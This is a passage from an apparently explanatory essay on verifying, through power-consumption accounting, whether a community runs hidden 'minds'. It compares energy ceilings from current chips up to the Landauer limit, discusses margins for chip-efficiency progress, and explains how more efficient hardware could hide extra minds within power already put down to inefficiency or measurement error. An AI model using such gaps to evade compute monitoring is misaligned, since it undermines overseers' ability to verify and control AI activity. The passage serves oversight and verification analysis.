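|---|---|---|
| Today's accelerators and servers | 1,000 | More efficient chips |
| Hardware as efficient as a 20-watt human brain | 50,000 | Hardware that is better than a brain |
| Conventional circuits at their best, with 100 steps per operation at 100 times kT ln 2 | 35 million | Fewer steps, or a different kind of circuit |
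| Landauer limit at 300 kelvins, with 100 bits erased per operation | 3.5 billion | Fewer erased bits, or heat released somewhere colder |
| Physical law, with no assumptions about the machine | No limit from energy alone | Nothing |

Ceilings further down the table are more secure but less useful. To rule out 1,000 hidden minds under the Landauer ceiling, a verifier would have to account for the example site's 100 megawatts to within about 0.3 watts, or three parts in a billion. A good grid meter is several hundred thousand times too coarse for that, so every site large enough to matter would fail the test, including sites with no computers.

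A ceiling based on known technology is useful to the verifier, but it needs a margin for progress. Demaine and colleagues cite a study finding that the energy efficiency of processors doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. At that pace, a community five years ahead of the verifier would have chips about nine times as efficient. With a tenfold margin, the verifier would have to treat 100 kilowatts, rather than a megawatt, as enough for 1,000 minds, and so measure power ten times as accurately.

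Past forecasts of chip progress have erred in both directions, so they give little guidance on how large the margin should be. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, recalls that a basic law of optics seemed to stop chipmakers from printing features much smaller than 70 nanometres with the light they used. They altered the patterns to compensate for the blurring and used the same light for chips of the 14-nanometre generation. But the industry had also expected processors to reach 10 gigahertz by the time they were actually running at 3 to 4.

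If the margin is too small, the verifier can't tell from the accounts. The community's extra minds would run on power that the verifier had already attributed to inefficiency or measurement error, so the balance would look normal. The verifier would have to learn about the better chips another way, such as by testing samples of the community's hardware, tracking its component purchases or talking to its engineers.
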